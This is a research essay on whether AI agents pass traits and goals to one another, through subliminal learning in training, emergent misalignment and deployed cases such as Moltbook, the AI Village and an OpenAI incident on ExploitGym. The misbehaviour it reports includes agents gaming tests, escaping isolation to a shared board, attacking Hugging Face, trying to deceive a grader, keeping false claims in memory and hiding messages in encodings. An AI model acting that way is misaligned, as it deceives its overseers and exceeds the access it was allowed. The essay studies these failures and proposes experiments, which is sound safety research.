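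The teacher's trait does affect the numbers it generates. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. This retained 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia, a family of small open models, but 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another family. The order of the numbers, or their fit with the prompt, therefore seems to matter more in OLMo.

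### Why a shared starting model matters

A short calculation shows why a student might pick up a trait from unrelated outputs. It follows the account of Cloud and colleagues' theorem that Zhang and Chen (2026) give in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let the teacher and student both start from weights $w_0$, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change $\Delta$. Let $z(w)$ be the model's outputs on the unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers. The teacher's change alters these outputs slightly:

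$$z(w_0+\Delta) - z(w_0) \approx J\Delta$$

where $J$ is the matrix that says how much each output moves when each weight moves. The student now takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If it minimises the squared difference, the step is

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

with $\eta$ a small positive number that sets the step's size. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is then

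$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. It moves partly towards it unless the change left no trace at all in the outputs. To connect this with the trait, let $L$ be a loss that is low when a model has the trait, and suppose the teacher acquired it through one training step, $\Delta = -\varepsilon\nabla L$. Then the student's step changes $L$ by about

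$$\nabla L\cdot\delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The student therefore gets a little closer to the trait without having trained on it.

A toy example shows why it matters whether a student starts from the same model as its teacher. The model has two weights and outputs their sum, and a higher second weight makes it like owls more. The teacher's second weight goes up by 1, so its output goes up by 1. If a student starts from the teacher's original weights, training it to match the new output raises both weights by a half, so it gains half of the teacher's added liking for owls. A different model might output the first weight minus the second. Training that model to raise its output by 1 would raise the first weight by a half and lower the second by a half, so it would like owls less. Matching the teacher's outputs needn't move a different model towards the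 teacher's trait, because its weights relate to its outputs in different ways.

The calculation guarantees only the first step, after which the student's weights and $J$ have both changed. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a whole training run in a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55 per cent of digits, where guessing would give about 10. The training steps pointed only very slightly towards better digit recognition on average (a cosine similarity of 0.0075), but about 78 per cent of them pointed that way. When the researchers removed that slight component from every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the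 student matched the spare outputs just as well.

In the owl experiment, a prompt changed the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, so the calculation doesn't directly apply. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest a link in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the prompt, students trained on the teacher's numbers picked up almost none of the prompted preference. Four animal preferences also didn't transfer in cases where adding the vector directly to the untrained model failed to produce them.

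Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared starting model is not strictly necessary. In Pythia, when teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of students came out with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and their typical gain was 35 percentage points. When both the initial weights and the order of the original training data differed, 19 per cent did, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. The original rule is therefore still a good guide to how strong the effect will be when students train on a teacher's text. (When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage.)

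Agents that work together often meet the condition. A company may run all of them on one model, and the model's developer may then fine-tune it on their logs.

### Does the effect depend on a cheap training method?

Most experiments on open models used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For each weight matrix $W_0$, the new one is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

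where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $r$, the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from this method. In their tests it was strongest at a middling rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), faded on either side, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning. That would have been reassuring for developers who retrain whole models.

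The replies have largely overturned this conclusion. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the hump disappeared, and the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned one. But with 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding more lists. Tang and colleagues independently found the effect under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, and *Subliminal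 Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students trained on numbers drew cats more often than the original model did.

So LoRA isn't necessary, but it lets the effect appear with far less data. Feng and colleagues suggest that limiting the update favours simple solutions, and that acquiring a preference for cats is a simpler way to reproduce a cat-loving model's numbers than memorising them. If they're right, a company that uses LoRA to adapt an open model to a modest set of its own logs is more exposed to the effect than one that retrains every weight on the same logs.

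Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that a preference learned under one system prompt may not appear under another, still stands, as far as I can tell. In one case, they trained a Qwen model under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. It then mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under that prompt, 13 per cent with an empty prompt and 1 per cent under its usual Qwen prompt, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues don't contradict this, because they used the same prompt for training and testing. Working agents usually keep the same standing instructions from one session to the next, so an agent retrained on its logs would run under the same prompt it learned the preference under. An experimenter who tests the retrained model with a blank prompt could miss the preference.

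*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students could pick up a teacher's tendency to cheat at chess, which is closer to an objective than a favourite animal is. The game runs on a computer that the model can operate, and the model can win only by hacking the game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. The researchers altered the teacher's activations to make it cheat, then trained students on lists of numbers it had written. The students tried to hack in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the model before this training and at most 7 per cent for students of teachers that hadn't been steered towards cheating. However, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which an ordinary chat log doesn't contain. The experiment also used only one game, so the students may have learned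 a habit for this kind of situation rather than a general aim of winning by any means.

### Narrow examples and broad changes in behaviour

A's gamed function can do harm without carrying a hidden signal, because a model trained on it can learn more from the visible cheat than how to write delivery functions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including support for AI dominance over humans, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for the same insecure code for a security class. The models seem to have learned something about what kind of character would write such code, which fits the view of Marks and colleagues that training picks out one character from the many a model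 can simulate. On that view, cutting B's message from the log removes the context that would excuse A's cheating.

Other character traits spread too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be sycophantic or to make things up in one subject did the same in others, such as health and car maintenance. The effect was weaker for an "evil" character.

Askin and colleagues tested where misalignment spreads by building training sets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), then misaligning a model on one combination at a time. The misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to a different task in the same subject. If this holds for code, a model trained on A's function would be more likely to game tests for a hospital's billing software than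 to give bad advice about parcels. Further training on good examples from almost any one combination brought misalignment close to zero.

The training method and model size also matter, but researchers disagree about how. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that LoRA training on insecure code brought out a misaligned persona in a model with 32 billion weights, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. It also reports a case of full fine-tuning at that size where removing the persona's direction from the activations cut misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent, so the persona can contribute to misalignment under full fine-tuning too.

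Training examples that are harmless individually can still do damage together, so checking each one may not catch the problem. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on behaviour that was right where it occurred, then tested them where the same behaviour would be wrong. On gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent, depending on the model. An agent team's logs could easily contain such examples, such as "Match the expected values exactly", which is good advice for reproducing a known result but bad advice for A's delivery function.

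*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested a filter on invented records of an AI using tools over many turns, which are closer to agent logs. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on these records raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information in a test scenario from 4.6 to about 24 per cent, and filtering them made no meaningful difference. However, fine-tuning on records written to be harmless also raised the rate, to 15.5 per cent. More than half of the increase may therefore come from fine-tuning on this type of material, which can weaken a model's safety training, rather than from harmful content that the filter missed. The models showed no scheming in separate tests, so they don't seem to have acquired a general aim of working against their users.

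### Agents that train themselves

Shao and colleagues tested self-training as well as memory. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a single model invents coding problems and learns by trying to solve them. Another, AgentGen, generates environments and planning tasks to train on. The researchers ran safety tests on published models from both systems, and every model did worse after self-training. They also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 training steps, testing the model every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually.

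A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer and focuses its training on the points where it recently failed. After self-training, it followed harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had previously avoided.

Shao and colleagues describe SEAgent's change as forgetting, and I think forgetting best explains the other cases too. The systems rewarded solving tasks but not caution, so caution faded. None of this shows that the agents wanted to cause harm, and no second agent was involved. But a developer that trains on logs chosen for success would similarly reward success and not caution. If B's arguments make A less careful and more successful on the tests, the training would favour what B asked for.

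### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained a model on logs of agents working with one another. The closest, in *The Moltbook Files* (2026), fine-tuned models on agents' posts from Moltbook. The models became less truthful and less aligned, but so did models trained on the same amount of human-written text from Reddit. The decline therefore seems to come from training on social media in general rather than on agents' posts in particular.

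In another experiment, reported in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in areas such as art, which made it misaligned. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's descriptions of itself. The copy became slightly more misaligned than the original, mostly in tests of what it did as an agent and less in what it said. Descriptions written by an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The researchers suggest that misalignment might spread this way between agents. Agents do write about themselves, in files like SOUL.md and in introductions to teammates, but in this experiment the researchers deliberately collected the descriptions and trained the copy on nothing else.

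A direct test would start with two teams of agents doing the same jobs on the same model, with one persuasive member added to one of the teams. The experimenter would put both sets of logs through an ordinary filter, train a copy of the model on each, and give both copies new jobs with empty files. If only the copy trained on the influenced team's logs gamed tests, the exchange would have changed the weights in a way that matters. Several variations would help to explain the result:

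- removing the persuasive messages but keeping the replies, to see whether the new model still needs an argument before it cheats
- mixing the influenced logs with increasing amounts of ordinary work, to find how much dilution the effect survives
- training by reward instead of imitation, with a grader that can and then can't detect gamed tests
- telling the new model that a gamed test will cost the user money, in case it only has a mistaken belief

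The dilution test seems most important to me. In Weckbecker and colleagues' work, a hidden animal preference weakened after passing through a few agents within one session. The training experiments show strong effects mainly when every example comes from the same biased source. Nobody knows how small a share of biased examples in a realistic log would be enough to produce an effect.

### Training on live use

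How soon an exchange could affect a model's weights depends on how often the company trains on data from its products. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train new models on chats and coding sessions from consumer users who allowed it, and said it would filter or obscure sensitive data. The policy did not cover business customers, and it may have changed since. Because this data is used to train a later model, any influence from an exchange would take months to appear. The filter should not remove B's argument, which contains no sensitive data.

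Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a much faster loop in September. Its autocomplete model received a reward when a user accepted a suggestion and a penalty when the user rejected one. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. This is reward training with the user as grader, so text that another agent has left in the project can't simply be copied into the weights. That text could still affect what the model suggests, and training would reinforce those suggestions if users accepted them. If agents rather than people accepted or rejected the suggestions, the agents' choices would determine the rewards.

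Redwood Research also considers a company that retrains a model every few days on its latest code, conversations and events, so that the model remembers them without having them in its context. This training is meant to carry information from one agent to its successors, so it would give B's message its best chance of having a lasting effect. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported that agents may retrain the model they run on, so the developer may not always be the one who decides whether to retrain it.

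### Text that agents publish

Agents also post on forums, write documentation and add code to public repositories. Developers collect text from the web to train new models, so an agent's writing can end up in the training data of a company that has never had access to the agent's logs. This route is slow, and the other text on the web dilutes the agent's influence.

Since most of those models don't share a starting point with the agent that wrote the text, hidden signals in it should be weak. The text's meaning transfers more easily between different models. Feng and colleagues describe phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, for example, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to that country. The preference can still pass to a different model. Follow-up work traced this to faint hints in the wording, which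 people and AI judges could often spot when they read the data closely. Nobody has tried to hide an agent's published opinions, so they don't have to get past such a filter.

People also affect what spreads by choosing what to keep and share. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trained a series of models, each on a selection of its predecessors' solutions to planning puzzles. Later models solved more puzzles and often found longer plans. Selecting only the good solutions acted as a reward, even though each model only imitated text. It is easy to check whether a puzzle solution works, but people may keep any code published by agents that passes its tests. A function that games those tests would then have the same advantage in public that it had in A's logs.

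## What has been observed in deployed agents

Public text can affect an agent before any developer trains a model on it. Many agents search the web or read social media while they work, so one system's post can enter another's context within minutes.

### Grok's extremist posts

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began praising Hitler in public replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". A few days later, xAI said that an update to the software around the model had, for 16 hours, made Grok susceptible to the posts it was reading, including extremist ones. The company tested Grok with parts of its instructions removed and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering and another not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the language model itself was not the cause.

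If xAI's explanation is right, the behaviour didn't require any exchange between AI systems. People's posts set the tone, xAI had instructed Grok to match it, and the behaviour stopped when xAI removed the instructions. Alternatively, a trait may have spread through public posts. Grok's replies are public, so a later run of Grok in the same thread can read what an earlier one wrote. This is consistent with xAI's explanation that the instructions made Grok reinforce whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

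Better evidence for spread came a week later from a newer model, Grok 4. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web. According to xAI, the search turned up the "MechaHitler" episode, and Grok 4 sometimes gave that as its name. The label had outlasted the 16 hours because it remained in public text that Grok 4 could find by searching. xAI then changed Grok 4's instructions.

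Grok 4 picked up a name when answering a question about itself, which looks more like a false belief than an objective. To test whether the behavior in the original incident spread through Grok's own earlier replies, an experimenter could give Grok the July instructions and two sets of threads, identical except that one contains those replies. The tests xAI described varied the instructions but not the threads.

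### Personas that people carry between chats

People can also carry text from one chat to another. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts to see how chatbots were interacting with users who had become absorbed in them. Many users had started posting on behalf of a persona that claimed to be conscious and kept returning to spirals and recursion, so Lopez calls these "spiral personas". Nearly all of them began on GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. There were almost no cases before January 2025, and the number jumped at the start of April.

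Some of the persistence came from ChatGPT, which from 10 April could remember past chats. The rest came from text that people copied. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this type in a fresh chat. A "spore" is a longer file describing one particular persona that lets a user restore it later or move it to another company's model, often at the persona's suggestion. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced such a persona about half the time. Users also pasted messages back and forth between two personas. In one case, the two switched to an encoding that their users probably couldn't read.

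It is less clear that the personas spread from one chat to the next, because the same model may have produced them repeatedly. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and mentions users who were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own discoveries. The timing also suggests that the model was the main cause. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, just before the jump, and the phenomenon subsided in August, when the company retired GPT-4o. If copying had been the main cause, retiring one model should have made less difference, because the seeds and spores were still online and other models could run them. However, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, and new cases kept appearing.

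The personas made similar requests for continuity between chats and for recognition, and they encouraged users to create more personas like them. Many of their manifestos were explicitly meant to reach the training data of later models. One would expect this consistency from an objective, but a few personas opposed the spiral ideology and seemed to be mirroring their users. If Marks and colleagues are right, a seed would select a character with these wishes without changing the model's default preferences.

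Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs in ways that also produce more personas. One commenter on the post objected that the users' beliefs could explain the behaviour, since a person who thinks a conscious being needs help will naturally post on its behalf. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, examines what the parasite view predicts. One possible prediction is that seeds that get users to share them will become more common over time, even if users' tastes stay the same. Testing this would require tracking successive versions of the seeds, much as Papadopoulos and colleagues tracked texts along their chain.

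### Attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook

On Moltbook, agents write the posts and other agents read them, so ideas can in principle spread without a person copying them. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million posts, running to 18 March 2026, for ideas that had spread from agent to agent. They first excluded a spam campaign for a digital token, which made up about half the posts, and then selected posts with suspicious wording, such as requests to repost or to overwrite an agent's instructions. This left about 35,000 posts. A model then classified about 2,000 of these, by roughly 400 authors, as real attempts to start something self-spreading.

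The researchers looked for other posts that shared links, phrases or meaning with these. One or a few accounts had written most of the posts in several groups that at first looked like successful outbreaks. In the most prominent case, a post contained a request for agents to write in a forum called m/askmoltys, copy the invitation into all their future posts and save the rule in memory. Seven accounts that posted at matching intervals wrote the great majority of the posts. Some other agents followed the request, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

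A short calculation shows why the ending is informative. Suppose the organised accounts publish $s$ posts in each round, and every post leads other agents to write $R$ copies in the next round. If $R$ is below 1, the total per round settles at the value $N$ for which

$$N = s + RN, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{s}{1-R}$$

In an invented example with $s = 100$ and $R = 0.1$, there are about 111 posts per round, falling to 11 and then 1 after the organised accounts stop. With $R = 0.9$, there are 1,000 posts per round, falling to 900 and then 810. Both cases look busy during the campaign, and only the posts made after it ends show whether agents are passing the idea on. On m/askmoltys, there were hardly any such posts.

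The one partial exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism. One account again wrote most of the posts, but other accounts continued briefly after it slowed down. The religion came with an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory, much like the altered script in the laboratory copy of the site, but other agents shared the command in fewer than ten posts. People had also been sharing the religion elsewhere online, so some of the agents may have joined because their owners told them to.

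The search looked for openly self-spreading language, so it would miss the kind of hidden preference that Weckbecker and colleagues studied. It also covered posts but not private files. If an agent saved the m/askmoltys rule and never posted again, the data would not show the change.

### The AI Village

The AI Village gives a better view of what agents save. It is a long-running project of AI Digest, a group that tracks AI capabilities. Kozobarich describes it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The project began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours a day, built on models from several companies. The agents share a group chat and work on a common goal, such as raising money for charity, for one to three weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file,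 and it summarises the file when it gets too long. Each new session starts with the file in the prompt.

These summaries tend to keep conclusions and lose the doubts that came with them. While working on global poverty, for example, the agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents took the reply as evidence that the tool was useful and saved that as a point to include in all further outreach. By the end of the campaign, they were writing that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people. The false claim lasted across many sessions, but throughout the campaign the agents pursued their assigned aim of getting charities to adopt the tool.

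In another incident, the agents came closer to adopting a shared value. They spent a day looking for a document they had imagined, and when people told them it didn't exist, they took the correction as an attempt to deceive them. One agent later wrote a history that describes this as the moment when agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements". A rule about whom to trust could affect many more later decisions than a mistaken fact about one charity would.

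Something similar happened in a game where some agents were secretly saboteurs. A technical fault made one agent, Claude Code, look suspicious, and the others voted it out. An administrator explained the fault the next day. The agents acknowledged the explanation but let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that Claude Code had falsely claimed technical problems. The report doesn't connect the two incidents, and there is reason to doubt that the first caused the second. Kozobarich finds that the agents usually accept correction from people and write long histories and guides they seldom reread, so the lesson may rarely have reached another agent's context.

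Agents in the Village can also lose sight of a goal within minutes. In one session, a plan for a scavenger hunt that people would take part in grew to include buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a relay across 24 time zones, as each agent praised the last idea and added another. No agent argued for a different goal, and every step seemed reasonable given the one before. This resembles the pattern continuation in the laboratory experiments more than persuasion.

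In a related case reported by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, some of an agent's mistaken assumptions survived compaction. This is weaker persistence than in the Village, where errors pass into new sessions through the memory file. The errors again concerned the agent's beliefs, not its objectives.

### Two weeks of testing in Agents of Chaos

Agents whose instructions can also be edited could in principle change more than their beliefs. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, set up such agents in OpenClaw, each with its own machine, email and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

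In the first case study, a researcher who wasn't the owner of an agent, Ash, asked it to keep a secret. Ash agreed but later revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking her twice to confirm, it reset its email setup and lost access to its mail. Ash had accepted a commitment to someone else and kept it even though this harmed its owner. But because the researcher kept asking throughout, the case doesn't meet Yoshizawa and Kanai's test. The lasting damage was to the mail setup, and there is no sign that Ash went on to value secrecy in other situations.

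Shapira and colleagues also report that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. In an exchange that Kozobarich describes from the same study, agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. However, they had all relied on the same sign of identity, which may have been compromised, and then treated their agreement as confirmation. A false belief could become established in the same way.

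The agents had little opportunity to develop their own aims. OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, and agents can schedule their own tasks. These agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal, even when the researchers told them to act autonomously. They usually asked a person for instructions, and people started most of the agents' activity.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

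The largest known case involved agents that were much more independent. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to use an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the best account. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

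The board was in a software repository that all the agents could reach, and it received more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Most of the agents that found it had a task that was impossible to do as specified, as are perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in ExploitGym. They came across the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the aim of passing without doing the task didn't come from other agents.

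Other agents did supply beliefs and plans. Within hours, the board contained a method for producing the answers the test asked for. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They passed this on to newcomers as fact, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the grader. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have scored full marks with the answers they had.

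The attack grew out of that effort. Some agents hoped that Hugging Face held records showing how the grading worked. Once one of them found a way in, participation on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
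|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these reasons serve the aim the agents already had. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. A few considered alerting a person, but none did.

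Helping the group is the best candidate for a new objective, because an agent can't have this objective before it knows the group exists. Many agents shared discoveries that were of no use to themselves, and some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task. The sacrifice was often small, which weakens the evidence that they had acquired a goal from others. The volunteers tended to be agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent with plenty of budget left agreed only after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chance of success was probably close to zero anyway.

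At least one agent, which had a better chance of passing, still put passing first. It had invented a way for agents to report back on the grading after they submitted their work, and it prepared to do this itself. Then it estimated that its own answer would probably pass and that the reporting might spoil it, so it removed the reporting mechanism minutes before submitting. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so their readiness to help may have come from training, and the board may only have given them an opportunity to act on it.

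#### What lasted, and what the agents reinvented

Before the July runs, OpenAI had accidentally tested whether deleting the shared text would stop the behaviour. Agents had used an earlier board in the same repository in late June. On 6 July, the company replaced the repository with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main board didn't know about any earlier one, and no written text had passed on the idea. The new agents ran on similar models, faced similar tasks and could reach the same kind of repository, which was apparently enough for them to invent the board again.

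Conventions give clearer evidence of transmission, because the transcripts sometimes show who copied whom. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for its messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently independently. This version spread, and a later agent referred to the new convention in its reasoning before making its own mailbox. On 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 adopted the practice that day. A later group of agents found the board and also began signing. The practice had outlasted the runs of the agents that introduced it, but it was a method of coordination and served whatever aims its users had.

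Plans could also pass from one agent to another. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents, most of them working on ways to deceive the imagined grader. Since the newcomer already had the same task, its plan may have come from the notes, but not its aim.

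Occasional faults reset some agents to an earlier state while they worked, wiping part of their context. Anything they had posted on the board remained, and some agents began to keep backup notes there. Comparing their behaviour just before a reset, just after it and after rereading the board would come close to the test for a lasting change.

The attack faded for reasons mostly unrelated to the agents' aims. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators. The investigators think something outside the agents shut them down, but they don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, so outsiders can't test how it behaves when given a solvable task and an empty board.

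### What case reports cannot show

None of these cases has a proper comparison group. The transcripts from the OpenAI incident come from agents that found the board, but tens of thousands of others ran at the same time. Some presumably had the same impossible tasks and never met another agent. If they tried equally hard to attack outside systems, the board mattered less than it seems to. Lopez began with people who were already posting for a persona, and the Village has no agents that work without a chat or memory files.

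Reports are also selective, because people have reason to investigate a dramatic failure but not an agent that quietly adopts a colleague's priorities and does harmless work with them. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and don't estimate how common they are. OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators could cover, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and everything after 13 July. The excluded material would be the most useful for judging whether changes persist. The investigators also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and found that it often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It may therefore have made the agents seem more coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were.

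People were involved in several of these cases, so it is hard to say how far an idea would have travelled without human help. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes spiral personas as a world of "humans posting on behalf of AIs", and those people chose what to copy and where to post it. On Moltbook, someone was probably running the seven synchronised accounts. Grok's instructions came from xAI, and researchers provoked much of what happened in Agents of Chaos. Nobody relayed the messages between OpenAI's agents, but nearly all of those agents ran on the same model and worked on the same kind of problem, so many of them could have arrived at the same aim independently.

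## Which deployment designs could let AI systems form goals as a culture does

People in a culture take up goals from one another, pass them on in altered form, and leave later generations with aims that no single person invented. If most of OpenAI's agents arrived at their aim independently, they weren't yet doing this. Whether AI agents could form goals this way depends largely on what their software saves, which other agents read it, and who decides what to keep.

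### What a culture needs to build up goals

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, use "culture" to mean any information that passes between individuals and can affect their behaviour, including values as well as knowledge. A culture evolves if its members differ, they learn from one another, and some ideas spread more than others. Vallinder and Hughes argue that language-model agents already meet these conditions. Companies build them on different models with different prompts, ideas pass between them in text or from one model to the next, and users keep the agents that do their jobs best.

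A culture can evolve in this sense without accumulating improvements. First names, for example, go in and out of fashion. For cumulative culture, Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, require a repeating cycle in which someone changes a behaviour, others learn the new version, and it works better than the old one by some measure. They cite an experiment in which a homing pigeon learned a route home, then flew it with an inexperienced partner. The researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird in the pair with a new one. After five generations, the routes were shorter than those of birds that had flown alone or always with the same partner.

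The pigeons got better at reaching a goal that stayed the same. For goals to build up too, a culture has to create new measures of success, which Mesoudi and Thornton call cultural niche construction. Nobody could want a better car tyre before there were cars, but the invention of cars gave manufacturers many new things to improve. As of 2018, researchers had seen this only in humans.

Something slightly similar happened on the OpenAI agents' message board. Because the agents believed that a grader read their transcripts, they developed a new standard for judging work, although their aim was still to pass the test.

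*An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) argues that selection alone can't explain culture, because people also deliberately rework ideas, and these changes outweigh random copying errors. Language models rework ideas too, as the agents in the mind-virus chain did when they made ideologies milder. How a model tends to change ideas could therefore matter as much as which ideas survive.

### Shared letters, strategies and stories

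In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents running on the same model met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models, everyone was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

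The interactions also gave the population a preference that its members didn't have at the start, so testing agents one at a time would not have revealed it. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction they chose M 56.3 per cent of the time, and populations were more likely to settle on M.

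Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it and identified repeating the letter as the best move after a match. They also point to a rule in the simulation that favours the last matched letter. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models assumed they had only one partner. If every agent stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the population would never agree.

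Either way, agents can share a convention without sharing a goal. The reply defines a convention as the outcome everyone expects where two or more actions would do equally well. Agents used M to earn points, which the prompt had told them to maximise. When the researchers added enough agents that always used the other letter, the rest switched to it. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. An agent that valued M for its own sake would have kept using it despite the losses.

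Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units, and they met in pairs in which the recipient got double what the donor gave away. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, donations grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o agents became less generous and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. The three Claude runs in which donations grew began with average donations of 50 to 54 per cent, and the other two with 44 and 47 per cent, so a small initial difference may have decided the outcome.

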